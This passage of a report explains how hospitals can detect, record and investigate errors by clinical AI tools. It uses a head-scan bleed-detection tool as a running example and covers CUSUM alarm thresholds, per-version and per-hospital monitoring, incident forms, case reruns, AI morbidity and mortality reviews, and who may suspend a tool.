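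Majithia and colleagues estimate that a recall at the first alert might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. That seems too high if patients would have received other devices instead, because Mynx's higher risk implies only about 516 extra complications among all 109,857 Mynx patients in the study. The estimate probably includes complications that would also have occurred with another device.

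DELTA could detect such a small difference because the registry recorded the device and any complications for every patient, and because about one patient in 80 had a complication. Dangerous misses by the head-scan tool are hundreds of times rarer. A registry of AI use would therefore need far more patients to produce an alert as quickly, unless the increase in errors were much larger.

### Pooling hospitals and separating versions

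The average time to an alarm falls in proportion to the number of scans under surveillance. With the earlier error rates and every miss found, Wald's approximation gives almost 12 years for a single hospital, seven months for 20 hospitals and three weeks for all 200. Hospitals that pool their data must define a dangerous miss the same way and share their scan volumes. They may also find different shares of their misses, so the expected total is a sum over hospitals:

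μ = Σ scans at hospital × accepted rate × share found at that hospital

Pooling hospitals' counts can hide a fault that affects only a few sites. When five US heart centers tested DELTA on an earlier group of patients, most of the excess complications that triggered one alert came from a single center. After a pooled alarm, analysts should check each hospital's count and may also want to run separate charts for different scanner models.

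Each software version needs its own count, starting at each hospital on the day the version is installed. Suppose the old version made 10 misses in a year, as expected, before a faulty update replaced it. If the analyst uses the maximized test with its one-year limit and misses occur at exactly the average pace for the faulty update, a restarted count leads to an alarm in about four weeks. A count that includes the old version takes about three months at the same limit, because the recent excess is averaged with a year of misses at the expected rate.

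If the vendor updates the tool every month and the chart restarts each time, few versions will run long enough to produce clear evidence, and 12 tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, again give a 46% chance of at least one. Small losses in accuracy from one version to the next could also go unnoticed. A second chart that runs across all versions would catch a gradual decline but would react more slowly to a sudden one.

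### Testing many patient groups

Testing patient groups separately multiplies false alarms in the same way. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 20 and test each group at 0.25%. Each group then requires more evidence, but separate tests can still find some faults much sooner than a test of the overall count. Suppose each group normally has 0.5 dangerous misses a year, and a fault adds 5 a year in one group. The overall rate rises from 10 to 15 a year, and a test designed to detect that change takes more than two years on average. The affected group's rate rises elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.5 a year, and the stricter test takes about seven months.

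With thousands of tests, this correction becomes too strict. England's health care regulator monitored deaths in about 1,200 patient groups at 160 hospital organizations, potentially requiring about 200,000 CUSUM charts (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012, *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*). Testing each chart at 5% would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The regulator instead aimed to keep false alarms below 10% of all alarms, which in practice meant a threshold of about 0.1% for each chart.

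The system produced about 30 alerts per quarter. Staff first checked whether a hospital's mix of patients or its way of recording data could explain an alert. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, they pursued 42 with the hospitals. In 2009–10, about 30% of alerts led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan. Many alerts therefore had harmless explanations even though they were not false in the statistical sense.

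### When one case is enough

Hospitals need to count errors when a single error doesn't clearly indicate a fault. The accepted version of the head-scan tool also misses bleeds, so one miss after the update is weak evidence that the update made the tool worse. Other errors, such as attaching one patient's result to another patient's scan, hardly ever occur in a working system. If the hospital confirms from the log that this has happened even once, it should investigate immediately, because waiting for more cases would only put more patients at risk.

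Wald's formula supports this distinction. With the limits used above, a single error soon after monitoring starts can trigger an alarm if that type of error is more than 18 times as frequent at the failing rate as at the accepted rate. A dangerous miss is only five times as frequent, so one is not enough. But if the accepted version misses a very large bleed once in ten years and a faulty version would miss five a year, the ratio is 50 and a single case is enough.

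A single case can also be conclusive if investigators can reproduce it. If the old version flags the bleed and the new one misses it on the same images every time, the update caused that error. Staff would still need to count misses to learn how common the fault is, but they could restore the old version first.

Experience with vaccines also supports taking single cases seriously. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* reviewed the first safety signals that the EU's medicines regulator identified for COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. All of them came from individual reports. Companies' comparisons of observed and expected counts produced some high ratios, but further assessment confirmed none of them as a harm of the vaccine. The review presents an industry perspective and covers only the early signals, so it does not show that statistical monitoring is useless, but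 it suggests that an alarm rule should never stop staff from acting on a convincing case.

### What a false alarm costs

A CUSUM chart with a lower limit detects faults sooner but raises more false alarms. The table gives the averages for the head-scan tool, assuming that hospitals find every miss and that the score is zero when the faulty update arrives.

| Limit (h) | Time between false alarms | Time to alarm after the faulty update | Dangerous misses before the alarm |
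|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1.8 years | 27 days | 3.7 |
| 4.8 | 8.8 years | 40 days | 5.5 |
| 6.4 | 44 years | 54 days | 7.5 |

If hospitals find only 6% of misses, detection takes about 17 times as long at every limit. Even with the lowest limit, detecting the fault would take about 15 months, so there would be little reason to choose a higher one.

When hospitals find every miss, the choice of limit depends on how often faults occur and what people do after an alarm. Raising the limit from 3.2 to 4.8 delays detection by 13 days, during which the faulty version causes about 1.5 more dangerous misses than the accepted version would. The higher limit also prevents about 0.44 false alarms a year. If a faulty version arrives once every five years, the higher limit therefore prevents about 2.2 false alarms and adds about 1.5 dangerous misses in that time. The lower limit is better if a false alarm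 does less than about two thirds as much harm as a dangerous miss.

A false alarm does little harm if it only leads an analyst to spend an afternoon checking logs. It can do much more if all 200 hospitals switch off the tool for a week, because the roughly 500 patients with bleeds scanned in that time lose the chance of an earlier reading. Hospitals can reduce this harm by using two limits. Spiegelhalter and colleagues mention default values of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. At the first limit, staff could check recent cases and review more scans. At the second, they could restore the previous version or suspend the tool.

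The threshold should also depend on how severe the error is. Majithia and colleagues argue that a signal of more deaths may justify action at a lower relative risk and with less certainty than a signal of minor complications. They also recommend setting thresholds for action in advance and considering how necessary the device is. They think doctors should tolerate little added risk from closure devices, which are convenient but rarely essential. Similarly, a hospital without a radiologist at night might reasonably keep a triage tool running while it investigates an alert, but one where radiologists read every scan within minutes would lose little by switching the tool off.

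A good threshold doesn't help if people dismiss the alarm. From mid-2007, two surveillance systems produced alerts about several outcomes at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital organization. The organization repeatedly blamed the alerts on problems with how it coded its data. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients.

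## How should a suspected AI error be recorded and investigated?

After an alarm or a convincing single case, a hospital has to find out why the software was wrong and whether its error harmed the patient. Unlike people who study drug reactions, investigators can run the same case again, provided someone saved both the case and the software in time.

### What a report should contain

Someone who was not there should be able to judge the AI's role from the report. The table lists the information needed to do this for a missed bleed and compares that list with Form 3500A, which companies and hospitals use for mandatory device reports, as described in the form's instructions (FDA, 2025).

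| Information | What to save after a missed bleed | Where it goes on the FDA form |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The images exactly as the tool received them | Free-text description |
| Output | The result, any score and any error message | Free-text description |
| Software and model version | The product's version and that of any AI model inside it | No separate box, though the device identifier can include the software version |
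| Settings or prompt | The threshold for flagging a scan, or the instructions to a language model | Free-text description |
| What the user saw and did | The screen, when the radiologist opened the scan, and what happened next | A box for the type of operator; the rest is free text |
| Time | When the scan, output, reading and treatment took place | Date of the event, or only the month or year if the day is unknown |
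| Outcome | Whether the bleed grew and how the patient fared | Detailed checkboxes |

A careful reporter can include all of this in the FDA form, but the form prompts for little of it. Its device section suits physical products, with fields for lot and serial numbers, an expiration date, and whether the device is available for evaluation. A hospital can't send back software that runs on the vendor's servers. This may be one reason so many reports about AI devices contain little detail.

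The manufacturer's report must also include codes for how the manufacturer evaluated the event and what it concluded, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit in my*, a section of the FDA device reporting rule. A manufacturer that did not evaluate a returned device must explain why.

EU manufacturers have had to use a new version of their incident form since May 2026, according to *Manufacturers of medical devices must report serious incidents using a new* (2026), a notice from the Finnish regulator Fimea. Veeva's *EU MIR Generation Data Mapping*, a manual for reporting software, shows that the form records the incident date as a range and includes a field for the production part of the device identifier, which for software contains the version. The form has required data on similar incidents since its 2018 redesign, according to the European Commission's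 *Questions and Answers document regarding the Implementation of the new Manufacturer Incident* (2020). These data help a regulator see whether an error is part of a pattern.

The product's version may still not be enough if the product relies on another company's model, which can change separately.

### How investigators judge drug reactions

Drug investigators often use six categories from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages its database of drug reactions.

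| WHO-UMC category | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else can explain the event, and it responded plausibly when the patient stopped the drug. If necessary, it also returned on restarting |
| Probable | The timing fits, other causes are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
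| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible |
| Unclassified | Investigators need more data and expect to get them |
| Unclassifiable | The information is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

The Naranjo score, published in 1981, turns similar reasoning into ten questions, with totals ranging from −4 to 13. Suppose a patient develops a rash after starting a drug (2 points), recovers after stopping it (1 point), and has no other likely cause (2 points). The total of 5 makes the drug a "probable" cause. If the rash returns when the patient restarts the drug, the total rises to 7. A "definite" rating requires at least 9. The case would reach 9 if earlier studies had also established that the drug can cause a rash and a doctor had confirmed this patient's rash objectively.

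Stopping a drug and then restarting it provides strong evidence about whether it caused a reaction, because both steps test the drug in the same patient. But doctors rarely restart a drug that may have caused a dangerous reaction, so investigators often have only the evidence from stopping it.

Only the FDA form's section for drugs and similar products has questions about whether the event stopped when use stopped and whether it came back when use resumed. Neither question would help with a missed bleed, because switching off the software does not shrink the bleed, and the patient's next scan is a new case.

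### Running the case again

Software allows a different test, which puts no patient at risk and which investigators can repeat as often as they like:

1. **Run the original images on the same version with the same settings.** If the tool misses the bleed again, the error is reproducible. If it flags the bleed, either its output varies or something was different the first time, such as an incomplete image transfer.
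2. **Run them on the previous version.** If that version flags the bleed every time and the new one never does, the update caused this miss. If both miss it, the weakness is older than the update.
3. **Change one part of the input at a time.** If the scan came from a new scanner, staff could reprocess the raw data with the old scanner's settings. If the tool then finds the bleed, the image settings probably mattered.

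One such case does not prove that the update made the tool worse overall, because the update may have fixed more misses than it caused. Finding out requires comparing both versions on many archived scans.

A rerun also tests only the path from the images to the output, whereas stopping and restarting a drug tests the whole path from the product to the patient's symptoms. For the head-scan tool, investigators can use the radiologists' work list to estimate how long the missed flag delayed the reading. If radiologists opened flagged scans within 10 minutes that night and the missed one waited four hours, a correct flag would probably have avoided almost all of that wait. Whether earlier treatment would have prevented the patient's disability is a medical judgment, as it is after any late diagnosis.

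### What a rerun cannot settle

Because generative AI's answers can vary, one correct rerun does little to rule out an error that occurs only in some runs. If an AI scribe makes a particular error in 10% of runs, investigators need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should then compare how often the versions before and after an update make the error. If the new version makes it in 20 of 100 runs and the old one in 2 of 100, the update made the error far more likely, but the old version might also have made the original error.

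The original model may no longer be available when a suspected error is investigated, because vendors replace models that run on their own servers. Rerunning the case on the replacement tests a different product. The hospital can prevent this only by getting the vendor to agree beforehand to keep old versions for a set period.

The information available to the AI at the time can also be lost. A program that suggested a drug at noon may have used a chart without the allergy that a nurse entered at 12:30, and anyone who reruns the case with the current chart will wrongly conclude that the program ignored the allergy. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by saving a time-stamped copy of the information behind each proposed action, along with the versions of the rules it applied. Each log entry also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous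 one, which makes later edits detectable, but someone with enough access could still delete or replace the log. The system has been demonstrated only on past data, not in live care.

Investigators can't rerun the clinician's decision, but they could show the case to other radiologists, some with the tool's output and some without it, and compare their readings. This would estimate how strongly the output influences radiologists in general. It couldn't establish what a particular tired radiologist would have done at 3 a.m. Participants may also look more carefully because they know they are in a study.

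### AI morbidity and mortality reviews

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they reconstruct a bad outcome without blaming individuals and decide what to change. Mui and colleagues propose similar reviews for clinical AI, in five steps:

1. **Detection.** A report, chart review, audit or monitoring alarm brings a possible error to light. The AI's role only has to be plausible.
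2. **Intake.** The clinician fills in 12 fields, including the tool, the input, the output, the possible harm and what a safe output would have been.
3. **Evidence preservation.** Staff save the input, output, version, screen context and logs. Investigators add technical details, such as the settings, and compare the approved use with the actual one.
4. **Review.** A group with clinical, technical and patient-safety expertise classifies the event by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the correction needed.
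5. **Follow-up.** The group gives each correction an owner and a deadline, and checks that it happens.

Clinicians do not have to investigate the software themselves, and a review can go ahead even if technical details are missing. The review group records an unknown software version or a lost log as a weakness that the hospital may need to fix. It does the same if a clinician used a chatbot that the hospital never approved and has no logs for.

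The only test so far involved five invented outpatient cases. In one, a patient's methotrexate bottle was labeled for daily use, and the AI recommended a refill at that dose. Patients take methotrexate weekly for rheumatoid arthritis, and daily doses can kill. Two clinicians classified each case on the four dimensions and agreed on all 20 classifications.

This is weak evidence that the method works. The raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and the cases contained clear textbook errors. The test did not involve logs, vendors or disputed facts, which are likely to cause most of the difficulty in a real investigation. Mui and colleagues call for trials in several institutions and note that reviews will over-represent errors that clinicians already recognized as involving AI.

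### One dangerous miss under review

Suppose the head-scan tool clears a scan at 1 a.m. A radiologist opens the scan at 5 a.m. and finds a bleed, which by then has grown and disabled the patient. The review group considers five explanations, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Model fault | The tool misses the bleed again on complete images of a kind it should handle | Restore the old version or retrain the model |
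| Bad input | The tool received incomplete or distorted images and flags the bleed on a good set | Check images before analysis |
| Misuse | Staff used the tool outside its instructions, for example on a child when it is only for adults | Block the use or train staff |
| Misleading display | The screen made an uncertain or partial result look final | Change the wording or layout |
| Over-reliance | A clinician had other reasons to suspect a bleed but trusted the result | Change the workflow and the training |

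The log shows that the tool received only 30 of the scan's 40 images, because a scanner upgrade had disrupted the transfer. The current and previous versions both miss the bleed when given those 30 images, but flag it when given all 40. The hospital would therefore gain nothing by going back to the previous version.

The incomplete scan is only part of the explanation. The tool arguably should have returned an error message, but it displayed "No bleed detected". The emergency doctor had written that the patient was confused and vomiting, and later told the group that they didn't phone the radiologist because of this message. That suggests over-reliance on the tool, although people who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was. The group could check how the same doctor and others handled similar patients whose scans the tool had cleared.

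The group then classifies the case:

- **Trigger:** a scanner upgrade that disrupted image transfer.
- **Mechanism:** the tool analyzed a partial scan and displayed a normal result.
- **Effect on care:** nobody asked for an urgent reading, and the diagnosis came four hours late.
- **Correction:** the hospital repairs the transfer within a day, and the vendor adds a check for missing images by an agreed date.

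### Near misses

If a radiologist had happened to open the scan at 1:05 a.m., the patient might have been unharmed, but investigators would have found the same fault. Of the faulty update's 50 dangerous misses a year, 40 injure no one, so a group that reviews only injuries would never examine them.

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes how Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When a report carries the flag, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. They record the potential for harm even if none occurred. A separate register holds complaints about usability, fairness and workflow, which may reveal a problem before it becomes a safety event.

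The flag adds little work, but Joyce and colleagues give no figures on whether it uncovers more errors. The flag also depends on someone knowing that AI was involved. A hospital could reduce this problem by automatically checking every report of a delayed diagnosis against its AI logs.

### Privacy, legal protection and sharing with the vendor

The vendor often needs the patient's data to find the fault. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* advises US hospitals to share only the minimum necessary data, under the contracts required by the health privacy law HIPAA. It also suggests that contracts define permitted uses, forbid vendors to re-identify patients and give hospitals a right to audit. Removing identifying details can interfere with an investigation. For example, a head scan may show enough of the face to identify someone, but software that removes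 the face also alters the images, so the AI may not repeat its error on the altered scan. The hospital may have to rerun the AI on the original scan itself or let the vendor do so under a strict agreement.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage sharing. US law gives some protection:

- The device reports that hospitals must file cannot serve as evidence in private lawsuits unless the reporter knew that they contained false information, according to FDA.
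- Material from an AI morbidity and mortality review may be confidential under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, if the hospital conducts the review within a qualifying safety system. The original medical records do not become confidential this way.

Joyce and colleagues want lawmakers to consider further liability protections for hospitals that share information about AI errors. Hospitals might then share more cases, but a broad protection might also make it harder for injured patients to find out what happened.

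Joyce and colleagues also recommend that hospitals require vendors to announce version changes that could affect safety, and agree on a process for reporting concerns. The hospital should save its own copy of the evidence before calling the vendor, because the vendor has an interest in the result and may control the only logs. The vendor may also know of similar cases at other hospitals, which could quickly change the review group's view of a miss that looked like bad luck.

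### Voluntary reporting to outside organizations

Hospitals should treat unsafe AI recommendations, biased outputs and major performance declines after an update like other patient-safety events, according to September 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group of health systems, companies and patient advocates. The guidance recommends that hospitals record these events internally and send confidential, "blinded" reports to an independent organization that can share the lessons, such as a patient safety organization, which is a federally listed body that collects such reports.

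All of this is voluntary. The Joint Commission and CHAI argue that new reporting duties could hold back innovation. CHAI (2026) has since published detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission has launched a voluntary certification program, according to 24x7. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the program assesses how a hospital governs AI and does not certify individual products. The guidance will probably influence future accreditation, according to the National Law Review. The guidance does not replace the reports that the FDA requires for AI that is a medical device.

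Blinding may encourage hospitals to report, but as with the FDA's public reports, an analyst may be unable to tell whether similar reports came from one hospital or several. The analyst also can't ask an unknown hospital for its logs. The independent organization could solve both problems by keeping the hospitals' identities and removing them only from the reports it shares. The shared reports should still include the product and version so that other hospitals can tell whether they use the same software.

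### Who may switch the system off and back on

A radiologist who doubts one result can ignore it, but stopping the tool for everyone is a bigger decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. This would happen if a radiologist found three missed bleeds on a Saturday night and only a manager who works weekdays could disable the tool.

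Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, wants hospitals to settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management divides this authority into overriding the tool, suspending it across a unit and bringing it back online, and suggests testing the arrangements in drills. For the head-scan tool, they might look like this:

| Decision | Who could take it | When |
|---|---|---|
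| Override one result | Any clinician who treats the patient or reads the scan | Immediately |
| Suspend the tool at one hospital | The senior radiologist on duty, at any hour | After a serious unexplained error or an agreed alarm |
| Withdraw a version everywhere | The vendor, or a regulator with the power to order it | When evidence points to a shared fault |
| Return the tool to use | A safety group independent of the vendor and of the team that runs the tool | After tests of the repair |

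Temporarily suspending the AI at one hospital does relatively little harm. In an average week, the two or three patients with bleeds scanned there would lose the chance of an earlier reading. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow in advance. For example, emergency doctors could phone the radiologist about every patient with signs of a bleed.

Before anyone restores an old version or installs a repair, staff should make sure that a copy of the suspected version exists.

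Switching the tool back on requires more evidence than switching it off. It isn't enough for the repaired version to flag the original bleed, because the vendor already knew the answer to that case. The safety group should also test it on archived bleeds that the vendor has not seen and, in the case above, on scans with images deliberately removed.
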